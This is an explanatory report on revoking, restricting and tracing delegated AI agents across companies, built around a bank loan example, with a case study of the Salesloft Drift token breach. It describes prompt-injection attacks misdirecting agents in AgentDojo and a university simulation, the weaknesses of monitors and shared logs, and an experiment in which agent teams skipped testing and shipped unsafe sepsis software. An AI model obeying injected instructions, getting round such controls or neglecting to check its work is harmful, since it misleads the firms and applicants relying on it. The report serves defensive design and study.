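For payslips, 5-minute tokens seem a sensible minimum safeguard, and live checks are probably worth the trouble because the bank runs both servers and the volume is low. Issuing a separate token for each application might help more. C's agent would then hold tokens only for payslips it had already received for checking, and the bank could immediately protect every later applicant by issuing no new tokens, without having to revoke any.

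All these figures count from the moment of withdrawal. They exclude the time people need to notice a fault and decide what to do, which can easily be longer.

The officer also needs to consider how the bank's own loan agent will respond. Without the payslips, C's agent returns no figures and B's agent reports a failure. If the loan agent refuses applicants whose income is unverified, cutting C off would make it refuse everybody, instead of wrongly refusing only applicants with one payslip format. The officer should first pause the loan agent, or make it set applications with unverified income aside for a person.

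### Warning other firms

Revocation works quickly inside the bank because the bank controls both servers. Between companies, it takes longer because one company must first notify the other. IT Brief Australia's *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* (2025) reports that systems relying on another organisation's login could not receive security updates afterwards, which might leave a session exposed for days or weeks.

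In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved final versions of three specifications that address this problem. Among them, the Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as "session revoked". According to a conference presentation at FOSDEM, the sender signs a message that identifies the event and the person, device or session concerned. The sender then pushes the message to the receiver, or the receiver collects it at intervals.

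Suppose B discovers that an attacker controls C's agent. B could send the bank a "session revoked" event for that agent, and the bank's servers could block the agent within seconds, without waiting for someone to read an email. If the bank collected events only every five minutes, up to 50 applications could again get through before the block.

The specifications suit agents in principle, since the OpenID Foundation wrote CAEP for "human or robotic users". But the sender and receiver must first agree to cooperate. The bank could arrange this in its contract with B, whereas it has no relationship with C. The receiver's own policy also determines whether it reduces access in response to a signal.

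The available events also concern security more than quality. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with a firm's rules. The bank would not learn from any of these events that an agent with valid credentials had started to misread payslips. B would have nothing to report until it noticed the errors and ended the session.

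### Two designs for restricting a whole chain

Researchers have proposed systems that would narrow permissions automatically, or check the whole chain whenever an agent asks for something. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes the distinction between recording and restricting a chain as a starting point. In this design, a gateway outside the AI model examines each action before it happens. A scope consists of the permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, together with a set X of forbidden combinations of actions. When an agent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose role permits scope 2, the gateway computes the new scope as

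(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The called agent may do only what both scopes permit, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. Suppose the bank's agent may read and update payslips and credit reports, and B's role allows it to read payslips and tax statements. B's agent may then only read payslips. It can't read the tax statements because the bank's agent had no access to them to pass on.

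The forbidden combinations address a weakness of ordinary tokens, which can permit actions that are harmful only when combined. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send emails, but it can leak the files by doing both. The gateway records earlier actions in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also keeps running totals, such as the number of irreversible actions. These totals carry over to agents further down the chain, so delegating doesn't reset them.

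Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one hop to the next, though it may stay the same if the bank's policy doesn't narrow it. The software also gave the expected result in all 99 test chains of two to eight hops. This confirms that the program follows its rules, though Muruaga wrote both the rules and the tests.

The more informative experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker tries to misdirect them. Muruaga assumed the attacker had already misdirected the agent, and inserted the harmful action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Attacks that sent data or money to an outsider succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The gateway reduced the success rate of destructive actions,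 such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulations, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Across 949 test cases, the protection lowered the rate at which agents completed the user's task by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting, and by 8.6 points when the experiment simulated a human who approved sensitive actions. The method also relies on someone listing the dangerous combinations correctly. On another benchmark, removing a single forbidden pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. The gateway does not catch a harmful action that is within an agent's scope and needs no second step, such as C's agent misreading payslips.

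A harder problem for the loan example is that one organisation has to run the gateway. Muruaga designed it for a company whose agents send every action through it. The bank's gateway would detect C's agent reading a payslip, but not what the agent then did on C's own systems. Even if the bank forbade the combination of reading a payslip and emailing it to an outsider, C's agent could do both without the gateway detecting it. The gateway also does not carry earlier actions over into a new session, so if the bank opened a session for each application, the gateway's tracking would reset every six seconds.

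Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add rules for delegation and scope to companies' existing access systems. They store delegations, such as "the lending officer delegates to the loan agent", as relations in a central database rather than as fixed content in a token. Whenever an agent requests a file, the system checks for a person who may see the file, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session of the agent in the right area of work. They prove that an agent gets access only if all three exist.

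If the bank deletes the relation between B's agent and C's agent, C loses access at the next request and B keeps it. If the bank deletes the relation between the lending officer and the loan agent, all three agents lose access together, unless another valid series of delegations connects them to the file. Exchanged tokens don't guarantee this, because C's token can remain valid after B's expires.

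Ibrahim and Li measured how long access checks took in synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack, the largest of which had around 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every test. Some checks in the larger models were much slower, and the mean time rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the same system without agents. The tests ran on a single laptop-class computer, so they exclude network delay between companies. They suggest that the computation is fast enough to check every request.

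Their design assumes a central system that all the agents can reach and trust. The bank could run one for its own documents and require B to register each delegation to another company. C's agent would get no documents until B registered the delegation, so the lending officer would learn about C in time to object. But B's other customers might each demand the same, and B would then have to report its subcontractors to dozens of separate databases. No common system exists that could replace them.

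### The state of the standards

Several proposals submitted to the IETF as Internet-Drafts would close some of these gaps. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after about six months unless their authors publish a new version. Anyone can submit one, so a draft does not show that the IETF supports the idea.

*Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Yuan, 2025) is the closest match to the A2A problem, but it has lapsed. It proposed embedding the context of A2A calls in tokens, but only within trusted domains, so it would not obviously have helped the bank with C. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) address the weakness of the nested "act" record. They observe that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges, and they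 define six ways to do it, some of which reveal only part of the chain. A company like B might accept partial disclosure more readily than giving a full list of its suppliers. An earlier version on the IETF website (2026) lists MCP and A2A systems among the intended uses.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to provide a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisational boundaries. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let an outside party, such as a security tool, ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens. This would be a broad measure in the loan example, because the lending desk is the user in the token and the request would cut off the bank's own agent along with B's and C's.

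| Draft | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yuan | A2A call context in tokens | Expired in April and archived |
| Parecki | Revoking all of a user's tokens | Version 06 expired on 29 August |
| McGuinness | Showing who acts for whom | Version 00 expired on 1 November |
| Watson | Expiry of refresh tokens | May version expired on 9 November |
| Prasad and colleagues | Validating the chain of actors | Version 01 active until 17 December |

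A bank that wanted to write one of these methods into a contract with B would have no finished standard to cite, though a new version may still replace an expired one. The bank could already require token exchange, short expiry times and live checks, because the standards for those have existed for years.

### What a withdrawal cannot reach

Revoking a token ends access only to systems the revoking party controls. The bank can block C's agent from its document server, but if the applicant has also let the agent fetch a missing page from the employer's payroll website, only the applicant or the payroll company can withdraw that permission.

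Revocation does not bring data back either. When the bank withdraws the 60-minute token after 10 minutes, C's agent may already have read 100 payslips, and with local checks it may read 500 more before the token expires. C could keep copies of them all. The bank can ask for the copies to be deleted, and its contract with B may let it insist, but it has no technical means to delete files on C's computers or to confirm that C has deleted them. The loans the bank refused because of wrong figures also stay refused until someone reopens them.

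C's agent can meanwhile keep working under credentials that didn't come from the bank. It can use D's model through C's own account, process payslips for B's other customers and send those customers figures that are wrong in the same way. It can also keep reading the bank's payslips if B's agent fetches them under its own name and forwards them. To prevent that, the bank would have to cut off B as well, and would lose every income check that B performs correctly.

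## The Salesloft Drift breach: withdrawing an AI chat agent's access at hundreds of companies

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy customer records from hundreds of companies, and the software firms involved had to cut off one supplier's access to all of them. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses add to their websites. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) describes it as a small chat icon in the corner of a homepage. Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought Drift in 2024. Many businesses had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, whose software stores customer records and support requests.

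The attackers stole the chat agent's tokens and presented them to Salesforce from other computers, as they could have done with any ordinary program's tokens. They didn't need to deceive the agent or use its AI model, and no agent delegated work to another. The case is still informative because the permission resembles the one bank A gives to B or C in the loan example. In both cases, a firm lets another company's software read its data, and when something goes wrong, people at several companies have to notice and cut off the access. One difference is that the bank runs its own document server, whereas Salesforce ran the servers that held the data and checked the tokens.

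### The course of the breach

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published Google's findings on the misuse in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft then hired Mandiant, Google's incident response division, to investigate how the attackers had obtained the tokens. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub from March to June, and later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give the dates of its decisions to close connections. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a detailed account of its own case.

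| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion at Salesloft begins | Clari/Salesloft |
| 8 August | First known misuse of Drift's tokens at Salesforce customers | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to reach email in a few Google Workspace accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 12 August | Attackers first enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account | Cloudflare |
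| 17 August | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases | Cloudflare |
| 18 August | Last known misuse at Salesforce customers | Larsen and colleagues |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Larsen and colleagues |
| 23 August | Both companies notify Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and removes all Salesloft software | Cloudflare |
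| 27 August | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift | Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email misuse and reports revoking those tokens | Larsen and colleagues |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables every Salesloft integration | Salesforce |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers | Cloudflare |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, until 16 September | Clari/Salesloft |

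The number of organisations is usually given as 700, but sources disagree on what that figure counts. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* gives Google's estimate as more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Larsen, in The Record's *Salesloft*, spoke of at least 700 victims. teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts* puts the total at roughly 760 companies and 1.5 billion records. Salesforce's first notice, *Security Advisory*, mentioned only "a small number of customers". Google kept its estimate unchanged after finding that the theft extended beyond Salesforce. About 700 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many organisations the breach exposed, but nobody has published a confirmed count of those that lost data.

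### How long it took to notice and to revoke

Twelve days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation, and the misuse seems to have gone undetected for nearly all of that time. In its first notice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* dates to 20 August, Salesloft said it had detected a problem that day and had already revoked the connections. Salesforce says its own security teams detected the problem, but doesn't say when. If they detected it earlier, the revocation took longer than a day.

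Once the companies revoked the app's access centrally, the attackers could no longer use it to reach Salesforce accounts, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). This removed a dangerous connection for hundreds of customers, who didn't have to do anything or even know about it. But it came too late for Cloudflare, where the attackers had finished three days earlier.

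The attackers explored Cloudflare's account for four and a half days before copying its support cases, so someone who recognised the first login as hostile would have had ample time to disconnect Drift by hand. Faster revocation alone would not have saved the data. The copying took just over three minutes, so a stolen token with only five minutes left could have been enough.

The revocation on 20 August also addressed only part of the problem. The attackers had used Drift's email tokens on 9 August, but Salesloft told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected, and repeated this on 26 August. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates Salesloft's correction, that the breach could affect every Drift integration, to 27 August. According to CyberScoop, Drift could connect to 58 outside tools. Google confirmed the misuse of the email tokens 19 days after it happened. A faster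 way to revoke tokens would have helped little while nobody knew they had been stolen.

Salesloft could not revoke every connection centrally. It could invalidate the OAuth tokens because it managed the keys behind them. But other customers had connected Drift to outside services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, and Clari/Salesloft told them to revoke each key themselves at the outside service. How quickly those connections closed therefore depended on when hundreds of separate administrators read the notice.

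Salesloft's first notice also asked customers to log in again and authorise a new connection between Drift and Salesforce. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, so customers who reconnected may have issued new tokens to a system that was still unsafe. Salesloft reported no evidence of continuing misuse, but its request was premature because it did not yet know how the attackers had obtained the original tokens. Salesforce removed this risk for its own customers a week after the notice by disabling the connection.

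### Who could see the misuse

Salesloft could not easily see the misuse because the attackers sent their requests directly to Salesforce, bypassing Drift's servers. But Salesloft could have discovered the earlier intrusion into its own systems, which began five months before the revocation.

Each customer could examine the activity in its own Salesforce account, but would have had to recognise it as hostile. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) reports that such attacks on Salesforce customers often looked like the normal behaviour of a connected app and caused none of the usual sign-in warnings. On 9 August, the attackers unsuccessfully tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. This single failed test was weak evidence of an attack, and Cloudflare connected it to the breach only afterwards. Cloudflare also reconstructed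 the copying from remaining logs, although the attackers had tried to delete the evidence.

Salesforce had the widest view because it could, in principle, compare accounts and notice the same unfamiliar computers using Drift's tokens at many customers. No single customer could detect that pattern, which probably explains why the warning came from the two suppliers rather than from one of the 700 organisations.

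### Customers that could act alone

Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempts failed because the company had restricted the account to approved network addresses. The restriction blocked the attackers before Okta's staff knew about the attempts, which they found in the logs only after hearing about the breach.

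Other Salesforce customers could have done the same. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had published its network addresses before the attack and that Salesforce let customers restrict connected apps by address. But Okta says that setting this up takes significant effort and that many other software providers don't offer it. Okta also recommends tying tokens to keys, a method that its own products support and that would also have stopped these attackers.

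Every customer could also disconnect Drift from its own Salesforce account at any time. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and invalidated the tokens itself after learning of the problem on 23 August. The central revocation had happened three days earlier, so this mainly protected Workday against a renewed connection. Elastic, a search software company, received no notification that the breach had affected it, but it investigated after the public disclosure on 26 August and found one exposed email account.

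Companies that no longer used Drift may have been the least likely to check whether they were affected. CyberScoop reports that Mandiant had identified one victim that was possibly a former customer, but had not yet confirmed this. If it was, its connection to Drift had stayed active after it stopped using the product, and it had little reason to read Salesloft's notices.

Salesforce's intervention was much broader than any customer's. On 28 August it cut off all Salesloft products, including the main sales platform, where Mandiant later found no evidence of compromise beyond limited reconnaissance. Users could no longer pass records between the two systems or see current sales forecasts. Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce re-enables Salesloft integrations except Drift following hacks* dates the restoration to 7 September. Ten days was a long disruption for a precaution, but Salesforce could not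 know on 28 August how far the attackers had got.

### What nobody could undo

After the theft, Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases for credentials and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. But customers may have pasted passwords for other systems into their support requests, and Cloudflare could not change those. It could only warn the customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Drift, and it did so 16 days after the theft.

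Some of the information can't be replaced. The Record's report on the victims includes the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple, which said someone had accessed customers' government IDs and dates of birth.

The stolen data also led to further break-ins. Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, confirmed that attackers had compromised it through tokens linked to Drift, according to teiss. ShinyHunters, an extortion group that had claimed responsibility for the Drift theft, said it used secrets from that theft to reach 285 more Salesforce accounts. The group had reason to exaggerate, but Okta also puts the number of organisations exposed through Gainsight at more than 200. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, dates the end of the exposure to 19 November, three months after Drift's tokens were revoked.

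### If the token holder were a working agent

In the loan example, C's agent might itself be the problem. It could hold its own valid token and work from C's usual network address, but misread payslips or follow an attacker's instructions. Neither the address restriction that protected Okta nor a token tied to C's key would stop it. The bank would have to judge the agent's work, which is harder than recognising an unfamiliar computer.

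Central revocation would also be harder. Salesloft managed Drift's OAuth connections for all its customers and could invalidate them together. C's agent might hold tokens from dozens of banks, each with its own authorisation server. Bank A could withdraw its token within minutes, but every other bank would have to withdraw its own, just as Drift customers with API keys had to revoke theirs.

They would first have to hear about the problem. Salesloft had direct relationships with its customers, yet Cloudflare learned of the breach three days after the revocation. In the loan example, the warning would probably have to pass through B. If C took three days to tell B, and B took another three to tell the bank, the lending officer would find out on the sixth day. Even if C had stopped its agent immediately, applicants the bank had wrongly refused would have spent those days looking for more expensive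 loans elsewhere.

An agent can also keep working after it loses access. While Salesforce and Salesloft were disconnected, Clari/Salesloft told customers that its own AI agents would continue to use the data they had last received. This was a convenience for sales teams, and the agents were not part of the breach. In the loan example, C's agent would likewise keep processing payslips it had already downloaded, and B's agent would keep reporting the resulting incomes to the bank.

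A precautionary shutdown would also disrupt the bank more than it did Drift's customers, who lost a chat window for 11 days. If the bank stopped automatic decisions for that long and received 4,800 applications a day, 52,800 applicants would have to wait or go to human staff. A lending officer who expects that disruption may hesitate to act on a suspicion.

Afterwards, the bank would need to find every decision that C's agent had influenced. Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft because the attackers did everything in one Salesforce account, with one set of logs. But the records of a single loan decision would be split among the bank, B and C, and the bank can read only its own.

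## Tracing actions through several companies: experiments and proposals

Suppose the applicant who earns 1,200 euros every two weeks complains about the refusal, and the lending officer wants to know where the wrong income came from. All three companies kept complete logs. The bank's log contains the application number, the identifier of the task it gave B and a monthly income of 1,200 euros. B's log contains that task and B's requests to C, which have different identifiers. C's log contains the payslips that B sent and the figures C's agent took from them.

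The officer has to ask B for the rest. B can find the bank's task quickly, but it may not have recorded which of its requests to C belonged to that task. If B serves ten banks of the same size, it sends C 100 payslips a minute. If B's agent takes up to 30 seconds to pass a payslip on, about 50 requests could be the right one. The amount narrows the search, though other applicants may have the same pay. The payslip itself would identify the request, but B and C may have deleted their copies to protect the applicant's privacy. A legal duty to keep logs would not solve this on its own, because each firm could comply using its own identifiers.

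Now suppose the bank's agent attaches the identifier loan-7314 to its request, and B's and C's agents copy it into every record they make for that application.

| Firm | Records under loan-7314 |
|---|---|
| Bank A | 10:00:00, payslip sent to B; 10:00:04, income of 1,200 a month received, loan refused |
| Company B | 10:00:01, payslip sent to C; 10:00:03, pay of 1,200 received, pay period "month" |
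| Company C | 10:00:02, payslip in format 12 read, pay period "month" |

The bank's copy of the payslip gives a pay period of two weeks, so the error began at C. The identifier is even more useful for tracing errors from C to the bank. Once C's engineer knows that the agent misreads format 12, C can list the identifiers of all payslips in that format, and B can forward those that belong to the bank. The lending officer would receive 240 identifiers for an eight-hour day and could reopen those applications. Nobody would have to send payslips or income figures to produce the list.

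### When several explanations fit the same logs

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call a system "delegation-observable" if, for every delegation, someone can reconstruct from the logs all the actions that agents took under it, including agents further down the chain. The reconstruction must not rely on guesses from the timing of actions, and it must work even when tasks overlap and agents retry failed steps.

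They prove that ordinary logs don't meet this standard. Suppose C's agent reads two payslips, e₁ and e₂, under two delegations, d₁ and d₂. Either e₁ belongs to d₁ and e₂ to d₂, or the reverse. If no field in the logs identifies the delegation, both possibilities produce the same logs, so nobody can tell from the logs which one happened. The proof extends this to any number of actions.

The proof is sound, but it comes close to restating its assumption that the logs contain nothing about delegation. (The paper's six-action example fails because its two supposedly different groupings are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.) Real logs contain clues, such as the amount of 1,200 euros, that can make one explanation much more likely. Mishra and Sharad used a simulation to examine the practical question of how often guesswork fails.

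Their own method uses a gateway between agents and tools. The gateway stamps each action with a delegation identifier, a link to any delegation that led to that one, the person or service that authorised the action, and a standard verb such as "read" or "share". If the delegation is unknown, the gateway marks the action as unbound. A session number alone would not be enough, because an agent may open several sessions when it retries a task, and the number doesn't show that one delegation led to another.

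The simulation had 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and ran each of three kinds of work 3,000 times. The table gives the median share of a delegation's actions that each conventional method found, followed by the median number of groupings that fitted the logs.

| Method | Parallel work in several tools | Agents that start other agents | Repeated attempts after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifiers only | 6%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 4%; 1 |
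| Actions close together in time | 100%; 169 | 100%; 10,856 | 100%; 130 |
| Both, plus user, agent and tool | 100%; 1,543 | 100%; 107,718 | 100%; 1,107 |

A trace identifier in this test follows one connected series of calls. When work ran in parallel, a delegation typically broke into 35 unconnected pieces, so searching by trace missed nearly everything. The identifier loan-7314 avoids this problem because every firm copies it, no matter which call triggered the action.

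The 100% figures alone don't show that a method grouped actions correctly, because the measure penalises missing actions but not wrongly included ones. A method that put the whole day's actions in one group would also score 100%. The gateway finds every action and leaves only one possible grouping, but this follows from its design and applies only to actions that pass through it. The simulation therefore shows how badly guesswork can perform, but it doesn't test how well the gateway would work in a real company.

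Storage and delay are unlikely to be obstacles. In a small deployment, the gateway added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. For the bank's 4,800 daily checks, with three records each, the added data would total about 3.6 megabytes a day.

Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis business, tested one gateway rather than several companies' gateways. Their protection against forged identifiers depends on the gateway issuing or validating them, so B and C would have to agree on whose identifiers to accept. The gateway records actions but not their content, so the officer could identify the faulty readings only if C also recorded the payslip format.

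### A simulation with one monitor for eight organisations

A shared monitor can also block harmful requests. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations modelled on universities, each with agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contact. They ran 14 kinds of attack on agents using five AI models, with up to 75 trials per attack. Most attacks took place inside one organisation, and the rest involved a second.

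They first ran the attacks without protection, then added checks in stages. The early checks covered the caller's identity and certificate, and whether the agent was running its approved model, tools and instructions. The last set of rules applied to every database read or write. The table shows the share of attempts stopped for six of the attacks.

| Attack | No checks | Identity, certificate and configuration checks | With database rules as well |
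|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials requests a record | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a request already processed | 15% | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 16% | 71% |
| Hidden text in the data misdirects the agent | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 29% | 32% |

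Across the 11 attacks tested at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them. Without the checks, only the models' own refusals stopped attacks. Two models never resisted the hidden text, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

The attack closest to the loan example is unauthorised delegation between organisations. In one run, one organisation's agent asked another's to mark a student as graduated, and the second agent saved the change. To block this, the database rule lets outsiders read records but not change them. It raised the share of attempts stopped from 16% to 71%, far more than the random swings of 10 to 25 points that Nguyen and Husain saw elsewhere. The rule missed some attempts because it applies only when the agent calls one particular function.

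However, a single monitor recorded every call in all eight organisations. When the second organisation's agent tried to save the change, the monitor could already trace the request to the first. Separate companies have no such monitor. C's server can identify B as the caller, but it can trace the request to bank A only if B passes that information on. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that real deployments would need signed tokens to do this, but they did not test any. The 71% therefore applies only where the origin of a request is always known.

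The simulated organisations also shared one log. Each entry contained a hash of the previous entry (a short fingerprint computed from its content), which made later edits detectable. But deleting the newest entries was undetectable, and anyone with an organisation's signing key could have written a false history. The log did flag requests that combined private data from two offices. No rule could block those requests without also blocking honest work. However, the log did not record who delegated to whom, so in its present form it could not be used to trace the refused loan to C.

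### Monitoring C through B

Without a common monitor, the bank depends on B. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, proposes making this dependence explicit. B would monitor C and send the bank a signed summary of C's performance with B's own status update. The bank would then monitor how well B monitors C, and a trusted third party would certify B's monitoring. The paper argues that this is more practical than having the bank monitor C directly, since the bank has no contract with C and B may not want to reveal its supplier.

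B is well placed to do this because it has both the payslip and C's figures. Suppose a person at B checks one in every hundred of the bank's payslips, or 48 a day, against C's figures. If one payslip in twenty is misread, the chance of finding at least one error on the first day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. At two minutes per payslip, this takes about an hour and a half a day.

But if B's agent checks only that C answered in the correct format, B will send the bank 240 favourable reports about wrong incomes. The sample report in the proposal gives a "quality score" of 0.87 without explaining how B would calculate it. A useful certificate would have to cover what B compares, how often, and who does the comparison.

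Tomašev and colleagues also want B to answer to the bank for C's mistakes and then seek compensation from C. For long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human who gave the task for new authority. If B refused the liability, its agent would have to ask the lending officer before sending payslips to C. The officer couldn't answer ten such questions a minute, but could approve or reject C once for all applications.

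### Whether agents check each other's work

The proposal assumes that someone at B checks C's work. Experiments give reason to doubt this if B leaves the checking to its agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programming agents, all running on the same model. Both had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

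With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points and 1 point with the other two models. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

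The researchers then used another model to read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix the problem. They also tended to stay within their assigned part of the job. Together, differences in testing, discovery and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This is evidence of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. However, the evidence is correlational, and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams also did worse on safety, but these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

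Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, reviewers who had to approve each piece of work, and an instruction that made every agent personally responsible for safety. None of these worked reliably, and neither did telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished product and could change any part of it.

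The reviewers' failure suggests a risk in monitoring C through B, because a signed approval from B's agent may mean little. But the agents in the experiment shared a goal and files, so it doesn't measure what happens between companies. Companies' agents could check each other less, since B's agent sees less of C's work, or more, since a paying customer may have stronger reasons to inspect what it buys.

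The remedy that worked needs some adaptation. Nobody at B can repair C's agent, but a named person at B could have authority to reject C's figures and have staff read the payslips instead. The bank could supply the written specification, including a rule that B must compare the pay period on the payslip with the period C reports. A contract that only made all three firms responsible for accuracy would resemble the instruction that failed.

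### The IETF's work on traceability

A common record format would let firms link their logs without building a separate system for each partner. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group to develop such a format. The proponents, from Ericsson and Microsoft among others, argued that existing logs and authorisation systems don't connect a user's intention, the delegations and the resulting actions across organisations.

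The first reactions included practical objections. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw considerable overlap with existing IETF groups. Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which some links use API keys or cookies instead of OAuth. Drift's customers had such a mix of credentials. The IETF's history of the request (2026) shows that it was declined on 6 July, but a session on the subject took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan mentions the session but does not report a decision.

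*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires in March 2027, sets out the proposed design. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents caused the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

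Under the draft, each party records its own actions, and a shared trace identifier links the records. A delegation record lists both agents, the permitted actions and the expiry time, and refers to the previous event. An independent service can store the records, or each agent can keep its own and send copies to the agent it deals with. A firm can also register a record in an append-only log and receive a receipt, after which it can't deny that the record existed.

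This would help the lending officer find the misread payslips and correct the refusals, but it would not prevent new ones, because the draft covers only investigation after the event. It also offers no remedy if a company refuses to record what happened, or if all the companies agree to falsify their records. The payslip fault is an easier case because C has no reason to hide its agent's readings, and the mistaken entry "month" is what the officer needs to see.

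### Tracing without revealing everything

Linked records can expose people's private information. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and leaves time for a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. A record of the traveller's instructions would reveal far more than a list of the airline websites the agent visited. Nguyen and Husain add that certificates and logs may also reveal which organisations work together and how often they communicate, information that B would rather keep from the bank.

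Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of each record and keeping the content elsewhere. This works for a payslip file, but anyone could find out an income by hashing every plausible amount and comparing the results with the registered hash. Adding a secret random value to each amount before hashing prevents this. The registration still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

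Signed partial records can protect B's commercial interests. B could confirm that a supplier read the payslip, and give the format and the pay period, without naming C. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that a trusted service issue reports under pseudonyms. But elsewhere in their proposal, B passes C's signed confirmation to the bank. The signature would normally reveal C's identity, so C would have to sign under a pseudonym too.

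They also propose zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let C prove it ran an agreed program correctly without showing the data. This would detect a secretly altered program but not the misread payslips, because C's agent runs as intended and still gets the pay period wrong.

The privacy risk from a shared identifier is easier to reduce. The draft allows a different identifier for each service, so B could replace loan-7314 with another number before contacting C and keep a table that matches the two. C couldn't link its records to the bank's, and the bank wouldn't learn C's name, but B could still match C's list of faulty readings to the bank's 240 applicants. The trail would end at B, however, if B lost the table or refused to use it. B could therefore deposit an encrypted copy with an independent auditor, who could produce the list of applicants for the lending officer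 even if B had gone out of business.

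## The Agent Payments Protocol: proof of permission and the reversal of purchases

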